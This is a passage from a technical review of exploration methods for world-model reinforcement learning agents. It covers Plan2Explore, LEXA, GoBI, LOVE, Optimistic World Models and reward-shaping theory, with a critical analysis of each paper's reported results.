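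Sekar and colleagues call this expected novelty. The boundary between retrospective and anticipatory methods is not sharp, and *Enter the Void* (Sundar, Luo and Wang, 2025) cites Plan2Explore once as each. Plan2Explore looks ahead during training, but its rollouts start from replayed states. In the environment, it follows the trained policy and doesn't replan when it reaches an unexpected state.

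### How Plan2Explore works

Plan2Explore consists of two algorithms. The first explores without any task reward:

1. Collect a few episodes with random actions to start the dataset.
2. Initialise a world model, an ensemble of five one-step predictors, and an exploration actor and critic.
3. Train the world model on the dataset.
4. Train the ensemble on the same dataset. Each member receives a latent state and an action and predicts the encoder's 1,024 features for the next image.
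5. Train the exploration actor and critic on imagined rollouts, with disagreement as the only reward.
6. Run the exploration actor in the environment and add the new episode to the dataset.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the exploration budget runs out, then keep the dataset and the world model.

The world model generates the rollouts in step 5 and the ensemble only scores them, so the ensemble members can be small networks that predict one step ahead. Sekar and colleagues also tried having the ensemble predict the deterministic part of the latent state, the random part, or both, but chose the encoder features.

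The second algorithm starts when somebody supplies a task:

1. Take the world model, the dataset and a reward function.
2. Initialise a reward predictor and a new actor and critic for the task.
3. Apply the reward function to the recorded sequences and train the reward predictor to reproduce the results.
4. Train the task actor and critic on imagined rollouts, with the predicted reward.
5. Run the task actor in the environment and record its score.
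6. Optionally, add that episode to the dataset and repeat from step 3.

This is zero-shot adaptation without step 6 and few-shot adaptation with it. "Zero-shot" is slightly misleading, since the task policy trains at length, though only inside the model.

Step 3 assumes that the reward function can score data the agent has already stored. Engineers who write their own reward function can usually arrange this, but it isn't possible if the environment only returns a reward when the agent acts. The dataset must also contain some rewarded states, or the task policy has nothing to learn from.

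### Results on 20 control tasks

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a benchmark of simulated bodies such as a pendulum, a hopping leg and a two-legged walker. The agents received only 64 × 64-pixel images. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps, the maximum score was 1,000, and every experiment used three random seeds.

The baselines for Plan2Explore all used the same Dreamer agent and model size. The curiosity baseline was rewarded with the world model's training loss. The MAX baseline adapted an earlier ensemble method from low-dimensional states to images. The retrospective baseline used the same disagreement reward as Plan2Explore but could plan only one step beyond the replay buffer. Another baseline took random actions, and ordinary Dreamer received the task reward throughout. MAX and the retrospective baseline ran on only eight of the tasks.

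| Average score | Plan2Explore | Curiosity | Random | Retrospective | MAX | Dreamer with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, 20 tasks, 3.5 million steps | 564 | 489 | 342 | – | – | 695 |
| Zero-shot, 8 tasks, 3.5 million steps | 637 | 442 | 218 | 227 | 172 | 702 |
| Few-shot, 8 tasks, 1 million steps plus 150,000 with task reward | 644 | 538 | 155 | 259 | 210 | 700 |

(The middle row averages the published scores for the eight tasks on which every method ran.)

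Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's average zero-shot score and 92% of its few-shot score, without any task reward during exploration. Sekar and colleagues describe the zero-shot result as almost matching Dreamer, which somewhat overstates it. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer on two of the 20 tasks, hopping (433 to 337) and spinning an object with a finger (655 to 334). Random exploration scored higher still on the spinning task, at 677, so Plan2Explore's advantage there can't come from its disagreement reward.

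Plan2Explore fell furthest behind Dreamer on a four-legged walking task, where it scored 183 to Dreamer's 921, and on the harder version of a reaching task, where it scored 67 to 438. Oddly, it scored 911 for making the two-legged walker walk but 331 for making it stand. A walker has to stay upright to walk, so gaps in what the model learned about the body don't easily explain the lower score. Perhaps the task policy failed to train properly, or three seeds were too few.

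Plan2Explore's lead over curiosity is also smaller than the averages suggest. Plan2Explore scored higher on 12 tasks and curiosity on 8, and about half of the difference in average score comes from a single task, swinging up a pendulum, where Plan2Explore scored 793 and curiosity scored 57.

Planning ahead had a clearer effect. With only one step of lookahead, disagreement scored 227, about the same as random actions at 218. The curiosity agent scored 442 despite having a less suitable reward. It could plan over full rollouts because Sekar and colleagues trained a network to predict its reward. So on these tasks, planning several steps ahead seems to matter at least as much as choosing the right measure.

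Exploring without reward first lowers performance if the task is already known and its reward is easy to reach. After 1.15 million steps in total, Dreamer averaged 700 and Plan2Explore averaged 644. Exploring first helps when one model has to support several tasks. Sekar and colleagues trained Dreamer to make a simulated cheetah run forwards, then used its data for three new tasks: running backwards, flipping forwards and flipping backwards. Dreamer did about as well as random exploration on these tasks, and Plan2Explore clearly outperformed Dreamer on all three.

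### Exploring to reach goals

*Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* (Mendonca, Rybkin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Latent Explorer Achiever (LEXA), which specifies a task with an image of the desired result instead of a reward function. LEXA trains two policies in imagination, using the same world model. The explorer maximises disagreement, much as in Plan2Explore. The achiever receives a latent state and a goal image and tries to reach the goal. Its practice goals are real images from the replay buffer, many of which the explorer found. The two policies also take equal turns acting in the environment, so that the achiever's attempts can correct errors in the model along the way to a goal.

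The achiever needs a measure of how close it is to the goal, and Mendonca and colleagues compared two. The first is the cosine similarity between the latent states of the current image and the goal image. The second is a network's prediction of how many steps separate the two images. The network trains on pairs of images from the achiever's own imagined rollouts. Because those pairs are never far apart, the researchers added pairs from different trajectories, labelled with the maximum distance.

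In tests, LEXA had to reach goals given as images in four simulated environments. A walker and a four-legged robot had to adopt poses, and robot arms had to move blocks between bins or operate kitchen objects. The table shows the percentage of goals each agent reached.

| Method | Kitchen | Bins | Four-legged robot | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEXA, predicted steps | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |
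| LEXA, cosine similarity | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |
| DDL (learned distance, no separate explorer) | 0.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| SkewFit (explores by choosing rare goals) | 0.2 | 15.8 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| DIAYN with LEXA's explorer | 0.0 | 13.7 | 13.8 | 0.3 |
| GCSL with LEXA's explorer | 0.0 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 1.1 |

Cosine similarity worked better for poses, where the robot's body determines most of the image. With objects in the scene, the achiever could raise the similarity by moving the arm to the right place without moving the objects. The predicted number of steps gives less weight to the arm, because moving it takes few steps.

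DIAYN and GCSL, two other methods for learning to reach goals, did poorly although they used LEXA's explorer, so good exploration data wasn't enough. It did seem necessary, since LEXA without its separate explorer failed to discover the harder bin tasks.

Mendonca and colleagues also compared LEXA with Plan2Explore's published scores on seven tasks, using goal images chosen to match the tasks' rewards. LEXA did better on four, including standing (957 to 331) and the harder reaching task (937 to 66). They stopped LEXA's training early for this comparison, which can favour LEXA if they chose the stopping point by its score.

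### Counting reachable states

An agent can also use a world model to avoid visits that would teach it little. *Go Beyond Imagination* (Fu, Peng and Lee, 2023) gives the example of someone looking for a fridge who opens a door and sees an empty room. A bonus for every new state would send an agent into the room, even though it can already predict what is there.

Their method, GoBI, keeps a list of states for the current episode. At each step it adds the current state and the states that the model predicts the agent could reach within a few steps. The bonus is the growth of the list, multiplied by a count-based factor for the new state:

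$$u_t = \frac{m_{t+1} - m_t}{\sqrt{N(s_{t+1})}}$$

Here $m_t$ is the length of the list and $N$ is the number of visits since training began. If the agent steps into a doorway it has visited four times and this adds five states to the list, the bonus is $5/\sqrt{4} = 2.5$. If it then walks into the empty room and the list already contains every state the agent could reach, the bonus is zero.

GoBI's policy, unlike Plan2Explore's, learns from real steps, and the model is used only to compute the bonus. Fu and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 random steps in Minigrid, a set of grid worlds with a new layout in every episode, where the agent has to find keys, open doors and reach a goal. The model predicted the result of each of the seven actions one step ahead. Averaged over four seeds, GoBI learned faster on all 12 tasks tested than NovelD, RIDE and RND, three methods without such a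 model. On one maze with blocked doors, it needed about a third as much data as NovelD. On another task, its policy was avoiding empty rooms after 3.5 million steps, while NovelD's still entered one after 11 million.

The list stores exact hash codes of predicted observations, so a wrong prediction can produce a new code, and the agent could earn a bonus for a state that doesn't exist. Fu and colleagues didn't expect hashing to remove such errors in Minigrid, but GoBI did well there with an imperfect model. Training the model further alongside the policy made no significant difference.

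### Exploration for driving

Khanzada and Kwon applied the Plan2Explore approach in CARLA, a driving simulator, using a DreamerV3 agent named InDRiVE. Unlike Sekar and colleagues, they did not train a task policy for their zero-shot test. They ran the exploration policy in a new town, where the agent completed most of its drives.

The uncertainty-seeking agent may have learned to drive properly because collisions, driving off the road and crossing lane markings all ended the episode. An agent that earns a positive bonus on average collects more of it by staying on the road, so these rules can teach some driving without a task reward. The test was also fairly simple. The agent's front view already showed each object type in its own colour, and the agent had no brake and no assigned route.

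For the few-shot test, Khanzada and Kwon froze the world model and trained a reward predictor, an actor and a critic for another 10,000 steps with a task reward. They compared three exploration signals with a DreamerV3 agent that had received the task reward for all 510,000 steps. The results are success percentages, averaged over four routes and five seeds:

| Training signal | Lane following, training town | Lane following, new town | Collision avoidance, training town | Collision avoidance, new town |
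|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, then task reward | 97.6 | 93.7 | 96.4 | 94.8 |
| RND, then task reward | 95.7 | 95.0 | 93.6 | 88.8 |
| ICM, then task reward | 81.7 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 85.0 |
| Task reward only | 100.0 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 88.4 |

The agent trained only on the task reward followed lanes perfectly in its training town, but its performance fell by 11 percentage points in the new one. The agent trained on disagreement fell by 4 points, although it had received the task reward for only 2% of its steps. This fits the cheetah result, in which broad exploration helped mainly on tasks outside the original training. However, two towns in the same simulator are limited evidence of generalisation.

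### Separate policies or a weighted sum

When the task reward is available from the start, an engineer can train separate policies for exploration and the task, or train one policy on the sum of the two rewards. With separate policies, the exploration bonus never enters the task policy's return, so the final policy isn't biased towards novelty. However, the agent has to train two actors and two critics, and the exploration policy uses environment interaction that the task policy could have used.

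A weighted sum needs only one policy. Cohen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulus*, a later version of *Uncovering Untapped Potential in Sample-Efficient World Model Agents*, compute it at every step of the imagined rollout:

$$\tilde r_t = w_{\text{ext}}\,\hat r_t + w_{\text{int}}\,u_t$$

The model predicts observations as sequences of discrete tokens. Its ensemble consists of four prediction heads, each trained on a different quarter of every batch. The signal $u_t$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the heads' predictions, which is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If two heads assign probability 1 to token A and the other two assign probability 1 to token B, the divergence is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. If all four assign probability 1/2 to each token, it is zero. With four heads, it can't exceed $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$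 nats.

Cohen and colleagues' bonus improved their agent's performance on tight budgets of 100,000 steps for Atari games, 500,000 for control tasks and 1 million for Craftax. They suspect that designers of data-efficient agents have rarely used a bonus because it seems like a bad idea when the agent has few steps to spare. Their agent also replays transitions with high model loss more often, which gives the model more training on them.

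Sundar and colleagues let the agent adjust the weight during an episode. Their planner adds a search to Dreamer, which generates 256 imagined trajectories from the current state and carries out the one with the highest average of

$$w_e E_t + (1 - w_e) R_t$$

where $E_t$ is the entropy of the predicted latent state and $R_t$ is the predicted reward. One small policy chooses $w_e$ and the length of the plan. Another decides how likely the agent is to replace its plan at each step. Since the agent tended to replan too often, they squared this probability, so that 0.5 becomes 0.25.

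At the end of training, the agent finished 3D mazes with three goals 50% faster than ordinary Dreamer, and its policy converged in 60% as many steps. In the hardest mazes, its episodes were 20% shorter on average, but their length varied more. It also did better than a version that replanned at every step, which suggests that part of the benefit comes from following a plan through.

Sundar and colleagues' choice of signal is harder to defend, because the entropy of a prediction includes aleatoric uncertainty. An agent seeking entropy would be drawn to a coin toss no matter how many times it had seen one. They acknowledge this and rely on the reward term to keep the agent away from noise. They compared the planner only with Dreamer and PPO, a common model-free method, so the experiment doesn't show whether entropy works better than disagreement. The mazes also gave rewards for exploring, getting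 close to goals and reaching them, so reward was less scarce than the paper's subtitle, *Planning to Seek Entropy When Reward is Scarce*, suggests.

### Choosing the weight and when to stop

The right weight depends on the scale of the signal and on the discount factor. A steady bonus of $b$ per step adds up to a discounted return of $b/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.997$, a bonus of 0.01 per step gives about 3.3, more than three times a single reward of 1 for completing the task. An agent could then get a higher return by continuing to wander than by completing the task, as long as the bonus lasts.

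A weight can also be too small. Sekar and colleagues multiplied their disagreement reward by 10,000, which helped in some environments. In Khanzada and Kwon's version, the average variance can't exceed about 0.03, even if all eight ensemble members are certain of different outcomes. DreamerV3 doesn't amplify returns whose spread is below 1, so when the signal is much smaller than that, the entropy term can dominate and keep the exploration policy close to random. Logging the average bonus per step first makes it easier to choose a weight.

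The meaning of $\alpha$ differs between versions of InDRiVE, which can cause mistakes. In the March 2025 version, Khanzada and Kwon write the mixed reward as $\alpha r^{\text{ext}} + (1-\alpha) r^{\text{int}}$, so $\alpha = 1$ means task reward only. In the December version, $\alpha$ is the intrinsic weight, so $\alpha = 1$ means exploration only.

Disagreement fades by itself as the model learns, but not always soon enough. Counts fade slowly in environments with a new layout in every episode. Fu and colleagues therefore also reduce the weight exponentially:

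$$\lambda = \lambda_0 (1-\rho)^{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of environment steps before the current episode. To halve the weight every million steps, $\rho$ has to be about $7 \times 10^{-7}$. A fixed schedule is easy to implement, but it takes no account of whether the agent has found the reward yet. If the weight reaches zero too early, the agent is left with the original sparse-reward problem.

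With separate policies, Plan2Explore's results suggest switching from exploration to the task fairly early. On the eight tasks with both results, it averaged 637 after 3.5 million steps of exploration, and 644 after 1 million steps of exploration plus 150,000 with the task reward. The early switch therefore gave about the same average score with a third of the total interaction. But the effect varied by task. With the early switch, the score on the easier reaching task rose from 531 to 849, while the score on hopping fell from 433 to 307. A more careful approach, which Sekar and colleagues used for their learning curves, is to save the model at intervals, train a task policy on each saved copy, and see whether the scores are still improving.

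### What can go wrong

The exploration critic has to predict returns from a reward that keeps changing. Suppose it has learned that a region gives a bonus of 0.1 per step, for a discounted total of 10 at $\gamma = 0.99$. After a few visits, the ensemble members' predictions move closer together and the bonus halves. The correct value is now 5, but the critic needs more updates to reach it, and until then the actor keeps returning to a region whose value is overestimated. Training in imagination reduces the problem because the agent recomputes disagreement for each rollout with the latest ensemble. An agent that stores the bonus with each transition and replays it later has outdated rewards as well as an outdated critic. Both approaches still use the critic's outdated estimate at the end of the rollout, which often makes up most of the return.

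Much of what is new to an agent has nothing to do with its task. Learning how a cheetah flips over is useful only if a later task requires flips. On the harder of two tasks in which a finger turns an object, Plan2Explore scored 271, while random exploration scored 464 and Dreamer 436. The exact reason is unclear, but the explorer may have spent its time on movements that didn't help with turning. Disagreement contains no information about the task, so a better estimate of uncertainty wouldn't fix this. The agent has to consider the task's reward when it decides what to explore.

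Novelty-seeking can also be dangerous. All the experiments described here took place in simulators, where a crash only requires a reset. On a real robot, the states with the least data are often those that a careful operator avoids, such as falls and collisions, and a disagreement bonus rewards the agent for reaching them until the model has seen enough of them. Khanzada and Kwon warn that seeking novelty alone can expose a vehicle to more unsafe events without making it better at its task. Their own agent's advantage in collision avoidance may come partly from the many different ways it crashed during training, and training a real car that way would be expensive.

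In the earlier version, Khanzada and Kwon subtracted 0.5 from the reward during exploration whenever the steering command exceeded a threshold. This makes driving smoother, but it doesn't prevent a collision at a moderate steering angle. A large enough bonus can also outweigh the penalty. Real hardware would need limits that the policy can't override, such as a separate controller that blocks unsafe commands.

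## Seeking uncertain but promising returns

An agent rewarded for disagreement about the next state seeks out any place where its model is unreliable, even if nothing there could affect the task. For example, a two-legged walker can fall over in many ways, and an ensemble's predictions of where its legs will land may differ for a long time. But if every member predicts that a fallen walker gets almost no reward, learning exactly how it lands won't change how the agent should act. An agent that measures its uncertainty about the return can ignore the fall and try gaits that might be faster than its current one.

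An agent can be fairly certain about the expected reward of an action it has never tried. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) uses an example where the reward is a linear function of the action. Suppose action $x$ earns $x\theta$ plus noise with a variance of 1, and the agent doesn't know $\theta$. After it has tried $x = 1$ a hundred times, its estimate of $\theta$ has a variance of about 0.01. A novelty bonus would still reward the agent for trying $x = 0.5$, because that action is new, even though the variance of its expected reward is only about $0.5^2 \times 0.01 = 0.0025$, a quarter of the variance for $x = 1$.

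Uncertainty about later states also has to propagate to the earlier states that lead to them. If an agent is unsure what a distant room is worth, it should be equally unsure about the corridor leading there. Osband and colleagues show that if a critic predicts a mean and a variance, and trains on an uncertain target with a squared-error loss, it ends up with a variance of zero one step earlier. An ensemble avoids this if each member trains its own critic on its own targets, because the members' disagreement about the room then carries over to the corridor. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses the term "deep exploration" for methods that can accept losses over several steps to gain information later.

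### Optimism and its weakness before the first reward

Optimism under uncertainty means acting as if the most favourable plausible model were true. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, write this as

$$\pi_n = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{M}_n} J(\pi, f)$$

where $J(\pi, f)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in model $f$, and $\mathcal{M}_n$ is the set of models that remain plausible after $n$ episodes. If the favourable model is right, the agent gets a high return. If it is wrong, the agent collects data that help to rule it out. Searching over policies and models together is usually too expensive, so practical methods approximate it.

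The principle can't guide exploration if every plausible model predicts the same return. An ensemble trained only on rewards of zero may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in states the agent has never visited. Its members then agree, so uncertainty appears low even in those unvisited states.

Osband and colleagues fix this by adding a different random network $p_k$ to each member's value estimate and never training it. In visited states, the trainable part learns to cancel $p_k$. Elsewhere the sum stays more or less random, so some member usually predicts a positive return. In each episode, the agent picks one member at random and acts on its value estimates.

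They tested this on a chain of $N$ steps where each move right gives a reward of $-0.01/N$ and reaching the far end gives 1. Always moving right yields a total of 0.99, and every other policy yields zero or less. Random exploration needs on the order of $2^N$ episodes. With 20 ensemble members, five seeds and chains of up to 60 steps, only the ensemble with random priors scaled well, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. Ensembles without priors beat random exploration but failed on long chains. The agents were model-free, so the experiment tests critics, but the predictions of a world-model agent's critics can collapse to zero in the same way.

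### How LOVE works

Seyde, Schwarting and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Plan Optimistically*, applied optimism to Dreamer. They call their agent LOVE, for Latent Optimistic Value Exploration. After each episode it does the following:

1. It trains five models on the replay buffer, each with its own transition model, reward predictor and critic. They share an encoder and decoder, so they all use the same latent space. Different starting weights and batch orders keep them distinct.
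2. From the same replayed state, each model generates its own 15-step imagined rollout under the current policy.
3. Each model adds up the λ-returns along its rollout, using its own rewards and critic. The result for model $i$ is $G_i$.
4. The agent computes the mean $\mu_G$ and standard deviation $\sigma_G$ of the five results.
5. An acquisition policy trains to maximise $\mu_G + \beta\sigma_G$, known as an upper confidence bound, and collects the next episode. A separate evaluation policy trains to maximise $\mu_G$ alone.

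Here is an example with two plans for a walker, scored by five members:

| Plan | Predicted returns | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the usual gait | 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.06 |
| B: a longer stride | 3, 7, 5, 4, 5 | 4.8 | 1.33 |

With $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses A. With $\beta = 0.3$, A scores 5.02 and B scores 5.20, so the agent tries the longer stride. The choice changes at $\beta \approx 0.16$. If B turns out to return 4, the members' predictions should move towards 4, and the agent should go back to A. The members might disagree far more about the next state after falling over than after either plan, but if all five predict a return of about 1, no reasonable $\beta$ would make the agent choose to fall.

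Seyde and colleagues start $\beta$ at zero and raise it by 0.001 per episode, so in this example the agent would switch to B after about 158 episodes. They warn that starting with a large $\beta$ may amplify noise from the random initial weights.

### What optimism adds to LOVE's scores

The most useful baseline is LVE, which is LOVE with $\beta$ fixed at zero. It has the same five models but no optimism. The others are Dreamer with a retuned learning rate and number of updates, and the same Dreamer with a curiosity bonus based on Plan2Explore. These are six of the 12 control tasks in the results table, with means and standard deviations over nine seeds after 300,000 steps:

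| Task | LOVE | LVE | Dreamer | Dreamer with curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run, sparse | 614 ± 262 | 606 ± 117 | 259 ± 280 | 514 ± 302 |
| Walker run, sparse | 234 ± 129 | 164 ± 151 | 78 ± 60 | 106 ± 120 |
| Walker walk, sparse | 935 ± 24 | 864 ± 135 | 584 ± 315 | 639 ± 277 |
| Hopper stand, sparse | 831 ± 72 | 778 ± 142 | 649 ± 212 | 530 ± 246 |
| Cartpole swing-up, sparse | 631 ± 259 | 192 ± 132 | 388 ± 245 | 219 ± 199 |
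| Finger spin | 584 ± 302 | 605 ± 306 | 348 ± 156 | 380 ± 173 |

LOVE clearly beats Dreamer on the first four tasks. LVE also beats Dreamer on most of them, and its average gain is about four-fifths of LOVE's, so most of the improvement on these tasks seems to come from averaging over five models. The exception is cartpole swing-up, where LOVE leads LVE by 439 points, or about 4.5 standard errors. On the other 11 tasks, the two differ by less than two standard errors. LOVE is ahead of LVE on 11 of the 12 tasks, which would be unlikely by chance, so optimism probably helps a little in general and a lot on at least one task.

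The paper's text doesn't match its table. In the text, which mentions five seeds, LOVE's average improvement on the first four tasks is 40% over Dreamer and 30% over both the curious agent and LVE. In the table, which is based on nine seeds, Dreamer is 46% below LOVE, the curious agent 35% and LVE only 11%. The benefit of optimism therefore looks considerably larger in the text than in the table.

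Seyde and colleagues also placed each agent in a trap with a narrow exit and no reward. LOVE escaped in five of six runs, LVE in three and Dreamer in two. This fits the idea that optimism helps before the first reward, but with only six runs per agent, chance could easily produce such a difference.

### Is return uncertainty really better than state uncertainty?

LOVE's lead over the curious agent is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the lead may come from the averaging. LVE, which has no exploration bonus, also beat the curious agent on the first four tasks.

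Sukhija and colleagues provide a counterargument. Their method adds next-state uncertainty to the task reward and plans with the average model:

$$J_n(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t, a_t) + \lambda_n \lVert\sigma_n(s_t, a_t)\rVert\Big]$$

They prove that if $\lambda_n$ is large enough, this is, with high probability, an upper bound on the true return of every policy. This holds because when rewards are bounded, an error in the predicted next state can only change the return by a limited amount, which a large enough bonus covers. The proof assumes well-calibrated uncertainty, which a neural network ensemble may not provide. The bound can also be loose, because uncertainty about how a walker falls raises it as much as uncertainty about a promising gait.

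In their experiments with Dreamer, which report the median of five seeds, the bonus made little difference on most visual tasks. It helped on finger spin and on the Atari game Venture, where ordinary Dreamer scored nothing. It also helped when they added a penalty for large actions to finger spin and cartpole, where ordinary Dreamer failed at both, as expected of an agent that learns the penalty for moving before it finds any reward. On a real remote-controlled car with sparse rewards, the baseline without the bonus learned to park in one of five attempts and otherwise stayed at the starting position. Combining state uncertainty with the task reward can therefore work well, but these results don't show whether LOVE's signal would have done better.

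### DreamerV3-XP

Bierling, Pasero and colleagues (2025), in *DreamerV3-XP*, use disagreement about predicted rewards. Each of $K$ models predicts its own future latent states, and DreamerV3's single reward predictor turns them into $K$ predicted rewards for every step. Write $m_j$ for the mean of these rewards at step $j$ and $V_j$ for their variance, dividing by $K$. The intrinsic reward adds the two and averages over an imagined rollout of length $L$:

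$$u_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=t}^{t+L}(m_j + V_j), \qquad \tilde r_t = \lambda r_t + (1-\lambda)u_t$$

If five models predict rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 for a step, the mean is 0.2 and the variance is 0.16, so the step contributes their sum, 0.36. If the last prediction is 0.1 instead, the mean falls to 0.02 but the variance falls to 0.0016, so the disagreement adds little. The balance between mean and variance therefore depends on the scale of the task's rewards. LOVE avoids this by using the standard deviation, which scales with the rewards in the same way as the mean. Sharing a reward predictor among the models is another weakness, because before the first reward it can predict zero for every latent state. The disagreement then disappears, however much the models differ.

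Bierling and colleagues describe lowering $\lambda$ over time, or when performance improves, to reduce exploration. In their formula, however, lowering $\lambda$ gives the intrinsic reward more weight, so anyone who implements the method should check which way to adjust it.

Bierling and colleagues tested the reward on Krull, an Atari game, and Cup Catch, a control task, with two seeds each. They report learning curves but no table of scores. Learning was slightly faster on Krull with a constant $\lambda$, and the schedules helped slightly on Cup Catch, where one run improved much faster than the rest. They call the gains modest, but two seeds are too few to establish even a modest gain. DreamerV3-XP's other change, which replays trajectories with high returns or large errors more often, reduced the dynamics model's loss on all five tasks they tried.

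### Optimistic World Models

Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic World Models*, put the optimism into the model's training. They start from a problem in control theory known as closed-loop identification. If a model wrongly predicts that a door is locked, the policy never tries it, and no data ever contradict the model. In 1982, P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed fitting the model to the data with a small bias towards high returns:

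$$\max_p\ \ \alpha J(p, \pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{(s,a,s')} \ln p(s' \mid s, a)$$

For DreamerV3, Mete and colleagues add this loss to the world model's usual ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{opt}} = -\alpha\sum_\ell A_\ell \ln p(\hat z_{\ell+1} \mid h_{\ell+1}) - \eta\sum_\ell H\big[p(\cdot \mid h_{\ell+1})\big]$$

Here $A_\ell$ is the imagined return minus the critic's estimate, scaled as in DreamerV3's actor update. The first term raises the probability of imagined transitions that led to a higher return than the critic's estimate, just as the actor update does for actions. The second term rewards entropy, so that the model's predictions don't concentrate on one outcome too soon. The method needs no ensemble. Training on one Atari game took 138 minutes instead of 115.

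The bias is larger for transitions that make up a smaller share of the data. Suppose a lever opens a door half the time, an open door is worth 1, and the policy always pulls the lever. If every transition in the buffer is a lever pull, the 1982 objective with $\alpha = 0.0001$ gives a predicted probability of 0.500025. If only one transition in 10,000 is a lever pull, the prediction rises to 0.71. At that rate, a buffer of ten million steps would still contain 1,000 pulls, enough to estimate the probability to within a few percentage points. A constant $\alpha$ thus favours rare transitions even when the agent has seen plenty of them. The bias is probably smaller in Optimistic DreamerV3, because its rollouts start from replayed states and so reach rare transitions less often. The theory requires $\alpha$ to shrink to zero, though more slowly than $1/t$. Mete and colleagues used a constant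 0.0001 and acknowledge that this may be too simple.

They report a mean human-normalised score of 152.68% on 26 Atari games with limited data, compared with 97.45% for DreamerV3. This score is 0% for random play and 100% for a human. However, Krull and Up N Down account for 53.6 of the 55.2 points of improvement. The table shows the Atari and control scores for ten seeds. The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the runs.

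| Task | Statistic | DreamerV3 | Optimistic DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | Mean | 8,320 | 16,816 |
| | Interquartile mean | 8,737 | 7,213 |
| | Median | 8,955 | 7,215 |
| Up N Down | Mean | 24,954 | 91,717 |
| | Interquartile mean | 14,107 | 69,470 |
| | Median | 14,185 | 51,325 |
| Private Eye | Mean | 894 | 1,676 |
| | Interquartile mean | 147 | 1,298 |
| | Median | 100 | 100 |
| Cartpole swing-up, sparse, from images | Mean | 752 | 796 |
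| | Median | 757 | 791 |
| Acrobot swing-up, sparse, from images | Mean | 14 | 39 |
| | Median | 0 | 36 |

The typical run on Krull got worse, but a few very high scores raised the mean. Scores on Up N Down improved on every measure, but the game has dense rewards, so this isn't evidence about sparse ones. Private Eye has sparse rewards, and more of the optimistic runs found rewards, though the median stayed at 100. On acrobot the relative gain was large, but both agents scored close to zero out of 1,000. Across all 26 games, the optimistic agent had the higher median on 12 and the lower on 11.

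The score tables give no standard deviations, although the learning curves show standard errors. On the ordinary acrobot task, optimism raised the mean score from 150 to 237 with joint positions and velocities as input, but lowered it from 259 to 219 with images. This suggests that differences of this size may be noise. With STORM, a transformer-based world model, the average Atari score over five seeds rose only from 75.90% to 80.68%. Setting $\alpha = 0.1$ made the agent too optimistic, and it did poorly on the sparse cartpole task.

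### Optimistic or just wrong?

Optimism helps when the model's estimate for the best plan is at least as high as that plan's true return. Overestimating other plans is not enough. Suppose plans A, B and C truly return 5, 4 and 8, and the model predicts 5, 7 and 3. The agent tries B, finds that it returns 4, goes back to A and never tries C, because the model underestimates it. Sukhija and colleagues' bound guarantees a high enough estimate for the best plan under their assumptions, but LOVE has no such guarantee. If all five members predict about 3 for C, their spread is small, and adding 0.3 times the spread barely raises the estimate.

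An optimistic estimate should also fall once the agent has tested it. In LOVE's pendulum experiment, the agent earned reward only when the pendulum was at the top. By episode 50 it had learned to spin the pendulum, and its critics' estimates differed for movements that might balance the pendulum at the top. By episode 100 the agent could balance it, and those estimates differed less. The critics' estimates still differed somewhat in states with little potential for improvement, which the agent had no reason to explore.

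Engineers can check this by comparing the acquisition policy's predicted return with its actual return in the environment, before and after training on the new data. If the overestimate persists after many visits, it is probably an ordinary model error, perhaps because the shared encoder gives two different situations the same latent state. Optimistic World Models have no ensemble spread to inspect, so engineers can instead compare the model's predictions on held-out transitions with those of an ordinary DreamerV3 model trained on the same data. If the optimistic model does noticeably worse on common transitions, $\alpha$ is too large.

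## Adding a signal without changing which policy is best

A bonus can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent with discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$ is in state A, where it can finish the task for a reward of 1. It can also walk to a neighbouring state B and back. If every step of this loop earns an uncertainty bonus of 0.2 that never fades, looping forever gives a discounted return of $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$, compared with 1 for finishing immediately. The best policy for the combined reward never finishes the task.

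In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) trained an agent in Mountain Car with a reward of −1 per step until it reached the goal, plus a bonus for its current distance from the bottom of the valley. The bonus got the car further uphill early in training, but the agent's final policies avoided the goal so that it could keep collecting the bonus. A smaller bonus might have prevented this, but Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* that shrinking a bonus can also make it less useful.

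### The shaping theorem

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that an added reward leaves the best policies unchanged if it has the form

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is a fixed, bounded function that gives each state a number. The proof adds up the discounted rewards over $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

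The potential of each state in between is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so these terms cancel and the sum telescopes. As $T$ grows, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, so every policy's return from $s_0$ changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The same argument gives $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Since the shift is the same for every action, the best action in each state does not change.

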